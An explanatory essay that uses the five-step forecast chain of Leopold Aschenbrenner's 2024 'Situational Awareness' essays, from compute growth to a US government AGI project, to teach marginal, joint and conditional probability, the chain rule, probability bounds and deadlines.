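# The joint probability of a forecast chain from compute growth to state control of AI

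## The 2024 essay and the terms of probability

*Situational Awareness* is a 165-page series of essays on the future of artificial intelligence (AI), published on June 4, 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a German researcher who had worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Aschenbrenner forecast that growth in computing power would lead to human-level AI within a few years, and that such AI would then speed up AI research itself. He expected the resulting systems to give their owner an overwhelming military lead, and the United States government to take charge of the work before the end of the decade. A reader can judge each forecast separately, but judging how much confidence the whole sequence deserves takes some elementary probability as well as facts about AI.

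In *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), a podcast interview released the same day as the essays, Dwarkesh Patel introduced his guest as a Columbia University valedictorian who had graduated at 19. Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI in 2023 and worked on its Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. By his account, as reported in The New Atlantis, he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety research document, and the company considered that a leak. He also has a financial interest in AI through an AI investment firm he launched alongside the essays. The firm now manages more than $10 billion, including an estimated $5 billion stake in the AI developer Anthropic, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* (November 2026).

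### From computing power to The Project

The argument begins with a count of orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One OOM is a tenfold change, so half an OOM is about threefold. In the first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner estimates that the computing power used to train the leading models has grown by about half an OOM a year for a decade and a half, mainly because companies kept spending more. He estimates that algorithms improve by roughly another half an OOM a year, so each year researchers need only about a third as much computation as the year before to reach the same performance. Effective compute is the computing power used in training multiplied by gains in the efficiency of algorithms, so a method that needs a tenth of the computation counts as much as a machine ten times the size.

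He estimates that effective compute rose by 4.5 to 6 OOMs between OpenAI's language models GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023. By his admittedly rough comparison, ability rose over the same years from a preschooler's to a smart high-school student's. He expects 3 to 6 further OOMs in the four years after GPT-4, with a best guess of about 5. That guess is a little bolder than it looks, because his best guess for algorithms is two OOMs, and the other three must come from physical computing power. He calls two more OOMs of computing power very likely but three merely plausible.

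Aschenbrenner adds a category he calls "unhobbling", which covers fixes that let a model use abilities it already has. One is letting a model write out its reasoning before it answers. Others would be giving it a web browser, or teaching it to plan and correct its own mistakes over a project lasting weeks. He cannot put these gains on the same scale as effective compute, but he thinks they are roughly as large. He relies on them to turn a chatbot into something like a remote colleague.

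Aschenbrenner argues that another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 could well bring artificial general intelligence, or AGI, by 2027. He uses AGI to mean AI that can do the job of an AI researcher or engineer. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024), a critical response to the series, instead describes AGI as technology that can automate complex knowledge work in general, at or above human level. A system could meet Aschenbrenner's definition before robots worked well or hospitals used it. He chose the job of AI researcher because the next step in his argument requires only that AI can do that job. He also names ways the forecast could fail at this point, mainly a shortage of text to train on. Developers had already used much of the internet, and he saw "a very real chance things stall out".

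The next step is the intelligence explosion, in which AI systems doing AI research cause rapid AI progress. The mathematician I. J. Good used the phrase in 1965, reasoning that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. Aschenbrenner's version, in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, starts from the few hundred researchers at a leading laboratory. He calculates that once a model can do their work, the chips available by about 2027 could run the equivalent of 100 million such researchers.

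He expects a millionfold increase in effort to speed up progress only tenfold, which would still fit a decade of algorithmic progress, or five or more orders of magnitude, into a year or less. His estimate is this low because the copies would have to share a limited supply of chips for their experiments, the last tenth of the work might take another year or two to automate, and discoveries get harder to make as the easy ones run out. Most of the gain would come from better software. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Forethought calls dramatic gains of this kind on existing hardware a "software intelligence explosion".

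Aschenbrenner takes the limit on chips most seriously, and he credits his friend James Bradbury with the most compelling statement of it. Tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning, yet they contribute rather little to the leading models, apparently because they lack computing power. If so, adding researchers without adding chips may achieve less than the headcount suggests. Aschenbrenner replies that most academics were working on other problems, did not know what the laboratories knew, and could not think at a hundred times human speed. These differences might make academics a poor guide to automated researchers, but they do not establish the factor of ten, which remains his judgement.

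The explosion ends in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the most capable humans. Aschenbrenner argues in *The Free World Must Prevail* that it would bring a decisive military advantage, enough to defeat even a rival with nuclear weapons. His main comparison is the Gulf War of 1991. The American-led coalition barely matched the Iraqi army in numbers, but its technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, and it won the ground war in 100 hours with 292 dead, compared with 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi dead. If superintelligent systems could fit a century of military research into less than a decade, a lead of one to three years might matter as much as the coalition's lead of 20 to 30.

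Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the comparison supports only half of the definition. For the other half, Aschenbrenner relies on hypothetical technologies: sensors that find the quietest submarines, swarms of tiny drones that sabotage missiles before launch, and robot factories that build thousands of interceptors for every incoming warhead. He thinks a lead of a couple of years would be enough, and that a lead of months might be enough if the intelligence explosion is fast. The lead needed for a decisive advantage therefore depends on how the previous step turns out.

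The last step is The Project, Aschenbrenner's name for a US government-led effort to build AGI and superintelligence. In the chapter *The Project*, he expects officials to react late and then suddenly, as they did in March 2020, when Congress went within weeks from paying little attention to Covid to approving relief spending worth more than 10% of GDP. He also cites the atomic bomb. The physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for an initial $6,000 in research funding, and the Manhattan Project followed a few years later. Aschenbrenner thinks that only a state could protect the technology from foreign spies, and that Washington would not let a chief executive control such a powerful weapon. The government might not literally nationalize the companies. They might instead merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) or work for the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. He presents this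 as a prediction, although he also calls The Project the only sane option.

### Five links, and how sure their author was

Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a blog review of how the predictions have fared, describes the essay as "a chain of dated forecasts". The word fits. A chain, in the sense that matters for probability, is a forecast that holds only if several events all happen, and each of those events is a link. Aschenbrenner's chain has five:

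1. compute growth
2. AGI timing
3. intelligence explosion
4. military decisiveness
5. state takeover

Others might divide the forecast differently. Dubach, for instance, makes the case for a government takeover depend on AI remaining controllable, as well as on rapid progress and high military stakes. Aschenbrenner devotes a separate chapter to keeping AI controllable, a problem he calls unsolved but solvable. Adding controllability as a sixth link would make the forecast more demanding.

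In the closing chapter, *Parting Thoughts*, Aschenbrenner calls the series "the single most likely scenario" for the rest of the decade, and adds that he has almost certainly got important parts of the story wrong. Axios, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), also said that he relied on a good deal of speculation. His two remarks are compatible, because the most likely scenario, called the modal scenario, can still be unlikely. Suppose a forecaster considers twelve ways the decade might go, and gives one of them a 12% chance and each of the others 8%. The first is the modal scenario, but it has an 88% chance of not happening. Aschenbrenner's phrase therefore means that he considers his story more likely than any one alternative, but it doesn't specify how likely.

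### Two trains and the chance of snow

The next terms are easiest to see in a case with two events. A traveller has to take two trains in succession on a winter day when it may snow. The trains run on separate lines, and a delay on one does not hold up the other. She arrives on time only if both are punctual. In this invented example, it snows on one day in five, and each train is punctual on 90% of clear days and 40% of snowy ones. Apart from the weather, nothing connects the punctuality of the two trains. Over 1,000 such days, the average results would be as follows.

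| Weather | Days | First train punctual | Second train punctual | Both punctual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 800 | 720 | 720 | 648 |
| Snow | 200 | 80 | 80 | 32 |
| All days | 1,000 | 800 | 800 | 680 |

The marginal probability of an event is its chance with nothing assumed about the other events. For each train it is 800 out of 1,000, or 80%. The joint probability is the chance that all the events in a set happen. The traveller cares about this figure, which is 680 out of 1,000, or 68%.

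A conditional probability is the chance of one event, given that certain others have happened. The second train was punctual on 680 of the 800 days when the first was punctual, so its chance of being punctual, given that the first was, is 680/800, or 85%. If A is a punctual first train and B is a punctual second one, P(A) and P(B) are both 0.80, P(B given A) is 0.85, and P(A and B) is 0.80 × 0.85, or 0.68.

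Two events are independent if learning that one happened does not change the chance of the other. The trains are not independent, since learning that the first is punctual raises the chance that the second is punctual from 80% to 85%. Neither train affects the other, but a punctual first train is evidence about the weather. Only one in ten such days is snowy, compared with one in five days overall. Snow is a common cause, a single fact that makes several events more likely, or less likely, together. If the trains were independent, the joint probability would be 0.80 × 0.80, or 64%. If snow always stopped both trains and nothing else ever delayed them, it would be 80%, the same as for one train alone.

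It is easy to confuse marginal and conditional probability in an argument about AI. Aschenbrenner writes that "of course the Feds would step in" if a laboratory developed superintelligence tomorrow. Someone who agrees has accepted a high conditional probability for link 5. The marginal probability of a government takeover also takes into account futures where superintelligence never arrives and Washington has much less reason to act, and futures where the government takes control for a different reason. Two readers who find every chapter convincing could both report "80%" five times and mean different things. One may be judging each chapter's claim on the assumption that the previous chapter is right, while the other may be judging each event by itself.

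### Two answers

Suppose, then, that each of the five links looks likely to a reader. How likely is the whole chain?

One answer is that the whole chain is unlikely, because the probabilities of its links have to be multiplied. If each of the five links has a marginal probability of 80%, again purely as an illustration, and the links are independent, the joint probability is 0.8^5, or about 33%. People who give this answer think that readers of a persuasive story miss how improbable it is because they accept each step without multiplying the probabilities.

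The other answer is that multiplying the separate figures counts one doubt five times, because the links tend to happen or fail together. If AI systems keep getting better as developers spend more on them, then AGI comes sooner, AI research becomes easier to automate, and generals and presidents have more reason to pay attention. If progress stalls, most of the chain fails at once. In the extreme case, where the five links all happen or all fail, 80% for each link gives 80% for the chain.

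## Five claims stated so that each can be checked

Both answers start from a probability for each link, and a probability needs a definite event. "AI will soon be very powerful" is so vague that it can hardly turn out false, so a link needs a form like "By the end of 2027, AI can do the whole job of a researcher at a leading laboratory." Aschenbrenner wrote an argument rather than a list of bets, so turning it into five events takes some interpretation. The dates below are his, except for link 4, which he never dated directly, and the tests are partly his.

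| Link | Event | Date | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Compute growth | Effective compute grows about one OOM a year, half from hardware and half from algorithms | Through 2027 | Four OOMs more than GPT-4 |
| 2. AGI timing | Models can do the job of an AI researcher or engineer | End of 2027 | A leading laboratory could hand over the whole job |
| 3. Intelligence explosion | Automated research fits a decade of algorithmic progress into about a year | Superintelligence by 2030 | Five or more OOMs from algorithms in about a year, ending in superintelligence |
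| 4. Military decisiveness | A lead of months to a few years is enough to defeat any rival | Roughly the early 2030s | The leader could disable every rival's nuclear forces without unacceptable damage in return |
| 5. State takeover | A US government AGI project is under way | Late 2026 to 2028 | The government directs the main effort to build AGI |

### Compute growth and the researcher's job

Link 1 is the easiest to quantify, but it is still somewhat imprecise. One OOM a year gives four OOMs in four years, while Aschenbrenner's best guess is about five. Counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to the end of 2027 gives nearly five years, which closes most of the gap. His range starts at three OOMs, so growth slower than one OOM a year could still fall within it.

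Outsiders can check the hardware half fairly well. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that training GPT-4 took between 8×10^24 and 4×10^25 arithmetic operations. Growth of half an OOM a year for four years would multiply that by 100, to roughly 10^27 operations. Algorithmic progress is harder to check because the leading laboratories have stopped publishing their efficiency gains. Aschenbrenner bases his figure of half an OOM a year on progress in image recognition between 2012 and 2021, and on an Epoch AI estimate for language models that he admits is less certain. He puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects the trend to stop. People could therefore agree about the hardware in 2027 and still disagree about whether link 1 held.

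For link 2, he writes that it is "strikingly plausible" that models will be able to do an AI researcher's work by 2027. Later in the same chapter he writes "We are on course for AGI by 2027", where AGI means systems that can automate almost any job a person could do remotely. In an addendum, he says that readers' modal year for AGI should fall "later this decade or so", and he warns that "the error bars are large". He therefore treats 2027 as plausible in one place and expected in another, while the addendum's date could be 2029. "By 2027" could also mean the start or the end of the year. The end is the fairer reading, since he counts his OOMs up to then.

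How much of the job a model has to do also matters. *From AGI to Superintelligence* includes a slower timetable, in which models in 2026 or 2027 work almost as well as engineers but have blind spots, and make research 1.5 to 2 times as fast. A year later they automate more than 90% of the work and at least triple the pace. In 2028 or 2029 they automate all of it and make research ten times as fast. If a laboratory had automated 90% of its research by the end of 2027, many people would say it had AGI, but it would still fail the test in the table. The test is strict because Aschenbrenner accepts the economists' point that people doing the last tenth of a job can delay the rest.

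Link 1 can hold while link 2 fails, for instance if the shortage of training text stops extra computation from producing much better models.

### The explosion and the lead

Link 3 requires both algorithmic progress at ten times the usual pace and superintelligence, and either could happen without the other. Aschenbrenner remarks that AI might go far beyond human level even at today's pace, given another four or eight years after AGI, but that would not be an intelligence explosion. A single burst of five OOMs that then died away would meet the speed requirement whether or not it led to superintelligence. He thinks such a burst is possible even if discoveries become too hard to find for the process to sustain itself.

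He calls it "strikingly plausible" that AI would go from AGI to superintelligence very quickly, perhaps in less than a year. He uses a firmer phrase, "our mainline expectation", for a wider range, from a few months to "at most just a few years". A three-year transition would fit that range but not the one-year claim. He also admits to "a lot of uncertainty over just how far it'll go".

The wording of link 4 depends on the length of the lead. *The Free World Must Prevail* says that a lead of one to three years "could mean" superiority on the scale of the Gulf War, that a couple of years "would mean complete dominance", and that a decisive lead of mere months is "plausible" if the explosion is rapid. It adds that the advantage "seems likely" to let its owner destroy a rival's nuclear deterrent in a first strike, but cautions that nobody knows the limits of science or how much practical friction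 would slow things down.

Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* offers a usable test of decisive advantage, which a state passes if it can disable all other states' nuclear arsenals at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return. That would mean destroying almost all of their missile silos, mobile launchers and nuclear-armed submarines. The test doesn't require a war, which makes it hard for outsiders to apply. A government might hide this ability, or mistakenly believe it has it.

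Link 4 also concerns the effect of a lead, which is separate from whether anyone has one. Aschenbrenner could be right about what a two-year lead is worth, but if the United States and China reached superintelligence in the same week, neither would have a decisive advantage. He expects that the whole existing American arsenal will "probably" be obsolete by the early 2030s.

### What readers make of "plausible" and "likely"

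To combine the links, a reader has to turn these phrases into percentages, and people do that very differently. In March 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped run the office responsible and later recalled the judgement in *Words of Estimative Probability*, took the phrase to mean about 65%. When he asked members of the board that oversaw the estimates, their figures ranged from 20% to 80%, according to an account that Collins (2018) quotes in *How likely is "likely"?*.

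In a larger test, reported in *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) showed 924 people sentences from American intelligence reports and asked what numbers the analysts had in mind. The official American scale defines "likely" as 55% to 80%, and gives similar ranges for other phrases. Participants who saw only the words gave ranges that overlapped with the official ones by 32% on average. Printing the official numbers in brackets beside each phrase raised that to 66%. A link to a table of definitions helped much less, and fewer than half of the people given the link clicked on it.

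People interpret "likely" more consistently than many other probability words. Even so, the average best estimate was 73% in that experiment and 54% in an earlier study that used sentences from climate reports. Official bodies also define it differently. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares scales in which "likely" means 66% to 90% for the European Food Safety Authority, 66% to 100% for the UN's climate panel and 60% to 90% for NATO.

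"Plausible" is probably worse. It was not among the phrases in Wintle's experiment, and the closest well-studied word is "possible". *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) compared 19 AI language models with an older synthesis of 20 studies of people. The people fell into two groups, one putting "possible" near zero and the other near 50%. They averaged about 37%, and the models averaged about 51%. *On the Accuracy*, an article by a CIA writer, treats "is possible" as no judgement of probability at all.

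"Strikingly" presumably signals a higher probability, but it may describe the forecast's importance as much as its likelihood. One reader might reasonably take "strikingly plausible" to mean 25%, for example, and another 65%. The phrase applies to both link 2 and link 3, so the choice of number affects the joint probability twice.

### Does each claim assume the one before it?

Aschenbrenner sounds more sure at the end of his forecast chain than at the beginning, though a forecaster would normally sound less sure with each added step. In the chapter summaries on the contents page of his June 2024 PDF, he writes that AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible", that automated researchers "could" do a decade's work in a year, that superintelligence "will give" a decisive military advantage, and that "we'll get" some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. In the chapter on that project, he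 says the open question is "not if but when" and calls the project "inevitable".

If a government project could happen only after AGI, its marginal probability could not be higher than AGI's, so it could not be inevitable while AGI is merely plausible. The wording makes better sense if the later claims are conditional, with each chapter assuming the conclusion of the one before. Some of his sentences have that form. In *The Project* he writes that the work will end up in government hands "If we are at all right about what we think we are building". The claim about military advantage concerns whoever leads on superintelligence, and so assumes that somebody has built it. *An AI Manhattan Project Is Not Inevitable*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, also treats the argument as conditional. It grants that investment will produce AGI and that AGI will matter to military competition, but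 disputes that a state takeover follows.

But Aschenbrenner also makes unconditional predictions with dates. He calls his main claim about The Project "descriptive", and in *Parting Thoughts* he writes that "Before the decade is out, we will have built superintelligence." The conditional reading is more charitable and fits most of the text. On that reading, the dates apply only if the earlier steps go as planned, and "inevitable" means highly probable given those steps.

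### A calendar in a different order

The chapters run from compute to AGI, then to the intelligence explosion, the military advantage and the government project. But Aschenbrenner's dates have the government project under way by "late 26/27/28", the intelligence explosion by 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence by 2030. Link 5 therefore comes before links 3 and 4. It may also come before link 2, because near the end of the chapter *The Project* Aschenbrenner says the task of whoever runs the project is to build AGI, "and to build it fast".

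On this timeline, officials take over before anyone has a decisive weapon, because they believe one is coming. Aschenbrenner expects that belief to spread among scientists, executives and officials as AI improves. A frightening demonstration might speed it up, such as a model that helps novices make bioweapons or hacks critical systems by itself. The discovery of Chinese spies inside American laboratories might also speed it up, and he thinks this is fairly likely to be a major part of the trigger. Similarly, the United States launched its full-scale effort to build an atomic bomb in December 1941, after British officials had concluded that a bomb was inevitable and more than three years before anyone tested one.

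The state takeover could therefore happen even if link 4 is false. Officials might accept the military argument in 2027, take charge of the laboratories, and learn in 2032 that submarines are still as hard to detect as before. Superintelligence could also be decisive without the government noticing in time. Aschenbrenner leaves open whether the government will understand the situation years ahead or only in the middle of the intelligence explosion. Link 5 depends on what officials believe by 2028 and what they are willing to do about it.

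Link 5 could also affect links 3 and 4. A national project that gathered the best researchers and most of the chips in one place might make the explosion happen sooner, and tighter security might preserve the lead over China that link 4 depends on.

A forecaster can still estimate the chance of link 5 given links 3 and 4, because a conditional probability does not require the condition to come first in time. An intelligence explosion in 2029 would be evidence about what officials could already see in 2028. But the forecaster should not treat the explosion as the cause of a takeover that the essay places before it.

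### How much control counts as a takeover

Link 5 is the most loosely defined of the five because The Project need not be literal nationalization. In the clearest case, the government forces the leading laboratories to merge and puts its own people in charge. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) analyses a scenario close to this, in which AGI development is centralised under the US government's direct control.

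The next option is a joint venture between the government, the laboratories and the large cloud computing companies. The firms would keep their shareholders, but the venture would work as an arm of national security. Defence contracts are looser still. The laboratories would remain separate private companies, but the Pentagon would decide much of what they built. Aschenbrenner notes that even his central version would be unusually private for a weapon of mass destruction, since American companies may make parts for nuclear weapons but may not possess a finished one.

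Voluntary commitments are the weakest form. AI companies made some to the White House in 2023, the year before the essay, so if such commitments counted, link 5 would have come true before Aschenbrenner predicted it. He mentions them only as a model for how companies might agree to a merger.

The figures below are invented to show how much the definition matters. Each row gives the chance that, by the end of 2028, the government goes as far as the named step but no further.

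| Furthest step by the end of 2028 | Chance (illustration) | This step or a stronger one |
|---|---|---|
| Forced merger | 5% | 5% |
| Joint venture | 10% | 15% |
| Defence contracts for building AGI | 20% | 35% |
| Voluntary commitments | 50% | 85% |
| None of these | 15% | 100% |

The forecaster behind this table could report the chance of "state takeover" as 5%, 15%, 35% or 85% without changing her beliefs about the US government, depending on how she defines the term. Two people who seem to disagree about the government may therefore only be using different definitions.

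Aschenbrenner's details suggest where to draw the line. He expects a core team of a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site, and a chain of command that does not end with a company's chief executive. He also expects Congress to be involved, because the project would cost trillions of dollars. An ordinary contract to supply the Pentagon with software has none of these features. A contract under which officials decide which systems a laboratory trains, who may work on them and who may use them has the most important one, a chain of command that goes above the chief executive. On a fair reading, link 5 holds if the government has the final say over the main American effort to build AGI, whoever owns the company doing the work. A narrow reading would also require a merger or public ownership, while a broad one would accept close cooperation in which the companies keep the final say.

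## How probability falls along a chain

Once a reader has decided what each link means and put a percentage on it, combining the percentages is arithmetic. The railway example already used the rule for two events, when it multiplied 80% by 85% to get 68%. In general,

P(1 and 2) = P(1) × P(2 given 1)

To add a third event, treat "1 and 2" as one event and multiply its probability by P(3 given 1 and 2). Two more steps of the same kind give the chain rule for five links:

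P(1 and 2 and 3 and 4 and 5) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × P(4 given 1 to 3) × P(5 given 1 to 4)

Counting cases shows why the chain rule works. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the decade could go 1,000 equally likely ways. Effective compute grows as forecast in 800 of them. AGI also arrives on time in 400 of those 800, an intelligence explosion follows in 200 of the 400, superintelligence proves militarily decisive in 120 of the 200, and the government takes control of AI in 60 of the 120. The chain rule multiplies 800/1,000 by 400/800, 200/400, 120/200 and 60/120. Each numerator cancels the next denominator, which leaves 60/1,000, or 6%, the share of cases in which all five events happen.

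The chain rule is exact even when the links are not independent. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how far to trust AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks, gives an example. Suppose an agent has two steps to complete, and both succeed only if the same coin lands heads. Each step has a probability of 1/2, and multiplying the two gives 1/4, but the true joint probability is 1/2. If the second step instead succeeds only on tails, each step still has a probability of 1/2, but the joint probability is zero. The chain rule gives the right answer in both cases because it multiplies the probability of the first step by the probability of the second given that the first succeeded, which is 1 when both steps need heads and 0 when the second needs tails.

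The rule also works in any order. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an intelligence explosion happens in 25 of 100 possible futures, a state takeover in 40, and both in 20. Starting with the explosion gives 25% × 80%, and starting with the takeover gives 40% × 50%, both of which equal 20%. Aschenbrenner's dates put the takeover before the explosion, but a forecaster can begin with whichever link is easiest to judge, as long as each later figure is conditional on all the links already used.

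The joint probability falls faster when the factors are smaller. The table shows the joint probability after each link if all the factors are equal.

| Each factor | Two links | Three links | Four links | Five links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 73% | 66% | 59% |
| 80% | 64% | 51% | 41% | 33% |
| 70% | 49% | 34% | 24% | 17% |
| 50% | 25% | 13% | 6% | 3% |

If all five links in a chain have equal probabilities, each has to be about 87% (the fifth root of one half) for the chain to be as likely as not, and about 98% for the chain to be 90% likely. A reader who is nearly sure of four links, at 95% each, but doubtful about the fifth, at 40%, gives the whole chain about 33%, the same as a reader who gives every link 80%.

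A long chain can still be very probable. In *Response to Plantinga's Argument from "Dwindling Probabilities"*, the philosopher Richard Swinburne (2004) imagines drawing 90 widgets at random from a box of 100 and finding that all of them are red. He suggests 90% as a reasonable chance that the other ten are red too. If each of those ten is a link in a chain, the conditional probabilities must average about 99%. They can be that high because the red widgets already drawn strongly support the next one being red. The number of links is therefore a poor guide to a chain's probability unless one also knows how strongly the earlier links support the later ones.

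### When only the separate chances are known

People often multiply marginal probabilities as if they were conditional ones. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) collects articles that Heuer wrote for use inside the CIA. In the chapter *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, he tells analysts to find the probability of a scenario by multiplying "the probabilities of each individual event". Three events at 70% each give 34%, and a fourth lowers the result to 24%. He does not say whether the 70% for the third event is conditional on the first two having happened. If it is, the result is exact; otherwise, it is exact only when the events are independent or the errors happen to cancel.

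The marginal probabilities alone set upper and lower limits on the chain's joint probability. The chain cannot be more likely than its least likely link, because it holds only if that link holds. The lower limit comes from adding the links' chances of failure. If each of five links has a 10% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is at most 50%, and it reaches 50% only if no two ever fail together. The chain therefore has at least a 50% chance of holding. For n links, the lower limit is the sum of the marginal probabilities minus (n − 1), or zero if that number is negative.

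| Marginal probability of each of five links | Lowest possible joint probability | If independent | Highest possible joint probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 59% | 90% |
| 80% | 0% | 33% | 80% |
| 70% | 0% | 17% | 70% |
| 50% | 0% | 3% | 50% |

Five links can each be 80% likely to hold and still have no chance of all holding together. This happens if there are five equally likely futures and a different link fails in each. Every link then holds in four of the five futures, but all five never hold in the same one. The joint probability reaches its upper limit of 80% when the links all hold or all fail together.

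If a reader gives each of five links a marginal probability of 80%, the probability of the whole chain could be anywhere from 0% to 80%. Where it falls in that range depends on how the links' failures overlap, which can matter more than whether a given link deserves 75% or 85%.

Official guidance sometimes leaves out the dependence between steps. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, warns project managers about milestones that wait for several jobs to finish. In GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation*, an electrical test and a plumbing test each have a 60% chance of finishing on time, and the chance that both do is 36%. A third test at 60% lowers it to 22%. These figures assume the tests are independent. If a shortage of inspectors could delay all of them, the chance that they all finish on time might be higher. The 60% figures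 alone allow anything from 20% to 60% for two tests and from 0% to 60% for three.

The warning is still useful. In February 2011, one delivery milestone for a US Coast Guard cutter had 57 lines of work leading into it. If each line had a 99% chance of being on time, a generous figure, and delays were independent, the milestone would have only a 56% chance of being on time. Depending on how delays were related, that chance could be anywhere from 43% to 99%.

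Success at one step often makes success at the next more likely, so multiplying the marginal probabilities gives too low a joint probability. Lin and colleagues found this when they ran two AI models through ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. Beyond the first few steps, the agents had completed every step correctly more often than the product of the separate success rates implied. When models answered chains of questions, only one of four set-ups showed this pattern, and only slightly.

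### The chain, its last event and the argument for it

Swinburne used his widget example in a dispute about religion, where the disagreement was over what a product of probabilities measures. Another philosopher, Alvin Plantinga, had examined the historical case for Christianity as a sequence of six claims, from the existence of God to a church that God preserves from error. He gave each claim a conditional probability of around 80% or 90%, which he considered generous, and the product was 35%. He concluded that historical argument could not make the central Christian doctrines very probable.

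Swinburne replied that 35% was the probability of all six claims together. The doctrines at the end might be true even if one of the intermediate claims was false, so their probability was 35% or more. Plantinga had formally acknowledged this, but Swinburne thought he gave it too little attention. To find the probability of the conclusion, one has to add up every route to it:

P(conclusion) = P(conclusion given the steps) × P(the steps) + P(conclusion given not all the steps) × P(not all the steps)

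Aschenbrenner's forecast has the same structure. Suppose, for illustration, that links 1 to 4 have a 20% chance of all holding, and that a state takeover is 80% likely if they do and 15% likely if they don't. The whole chain then has a probability of 0.20 × 0.80, or 16%. A takeover could also happen even if an earlier link fails, for instance because officials act on a military threat that never materialises. This adds 0.80 × 0.15, or 12%. The total probability of a takeover is therefore 28%, and treating the chain's 16% as the total would leave out more than two-fifths of it.

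Showing that the chain is unlikely therefore does not show that a takeover is unlikely. An official deciding whether to prepare for a takeover needs its probability, 28%, while the chain's 16% matters to anyone judging whether the essay describes the decade correctly.

The strength of the argument is separate from the probability of the chain. It depends on how much links 1 to 4 would support link 5 if they were true. In the illustration they raise its probability from 15% to 80%, so the argument is strong even though the chain is improbable. By contrast, someone who expects Washington to take control whatever happens might put the probability of a takeover at 80% with or without the earlier links. The essay's argument would then give her no further reason to expect one.

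The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) sets out a theorem that Patrick Suppes first established in 1966. In a deductively valid argument, where true premises would make the conclusion certain, the uncertainty of the conclusion (1 minus its probability) cannot exceed the sum of the premises' uncertainties. If five premises are each 90% probable, their uncertainties add up to 50%, so the conclusion is at least 50% probable. The lower limit for a chain came from adding the chances of failure in the same way. The conclusion may be much more probable than that, since it may be true for other reasons.

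The philosopher Ernest Adams refined the theorem for arguments with redundant premises. Suppose a conclusion follows from premise A together with either B or C, and the uncertainties of A, B and C are 1/11, 2/11 and 2/11. Adding these gives the conclusion a maximum uncertainty of 5/11. But the conclusion still follows if only one of B and C is false, so Adams gives each half weight. This lowers the maximum uncertainty to 3/11 and raises the conclusion's guaranteed minimum probability from 55% to 73%. Aschenbrenner's two main reasons for a takeover, foreign spying and the power of chief executives, may work like B and C. If either would be enough by itself, doubt about one of them weakens the argument less than doubt about a link that everything else depends on.

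Swinburne also pointed out that, although adding a link can never make a chain more probable on the same evidence, two links may be more probable on today's evidence than one link was on yesterday's. Suppose a reader in June 2024 gave the compute link 60%. After two more years of data, she might give it 95%, and give AGI on time 70% if compute grows as forecast. She would then put the two together at about 67%, which is higher than her old figure for compute alone. Her estimates would still be consistent, because 67% is lower than her new figure for compute.

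### Deadlines

Aschenbrenner's links have dates, which makes the whole chain less likely to come true. Heuer noted that shortening the period of a forecast lowers its probability. In his example, an event with a 5% chance of happening in the coming month might have a 60% chance over a year, at 5% a month for 12 months. Whether 60% is right depends on what the monthly 5% means, which forecasters seldom specify. If it is the chance, as seen from today, that the event falls in any given month, the yearly chance is 60%. If it is the chance in each month given that the event has not happened yet, the probability that it fails to occur all year is 0.95^12, or 54%, so the yearly chance is 46%.

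When one event has to wait for another, the delays add up. If three independent waits follow one another, and each is equally likely to last one, two or three years, there are 27 equally likely combinations. Only four of them total four years or less. One has three one-year waits, and the other three have two one-year waits and one two-year wait. The chance that all three waits end within four years is therefore 4 in 27, or about 15%, although each wait alone has a two-thirds chance of ending within two years.

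The chain rule gives the same result step by step. If the first wait lasts one year, the other two must take no more than three years in total, which has a probability of 3/9. If it lasts two years, each of the others must last exactly one, which has a probability of 1/9. If it lasts three years, the probability is zero, because the other two need at least two more. Averaging the three cases gives 4/27. The dates on which the waits end depend on one another even though the lengths of the waits are independent, because a late finish leaves less time for the waits that follow.

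Suppose instead that the three waits are always equal, all one, two or three years long. The total is then three, six or nine years, and the chance of finishing within four years is 1 in 3, more than double the chance when the waits are independent.

| Deadline | Independent waits | Waits always equal |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 4% | 33% |
| 4 years | 15% | 33% |
| 5 years | 37% | 33% |
| 6 years | 63% | 67% |
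| 7 years | 85% | 67% |
| 8 years | 96% | 67% |
| 9 years | 100% | 100% |

If the three waits run fast or slow together, the early deadlines become much easier to meet, but an eight-year deadline becomes harder, because when one wait is slow the other two are slow as well. Connected links therefore help the forecaster only when the deadline is tight, as most of Aschenbrenner's are.

Dates also widen the gap between the probability of a chain and the probability of its last event. If AGI arrived in early 2029 and led to superintelligence within a year, Aschenbrenner would be right about superintelligence by 2030, but the chain would still fail because link 2 requires AGI by the end of 2027.

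### A forecast that readers multiplied

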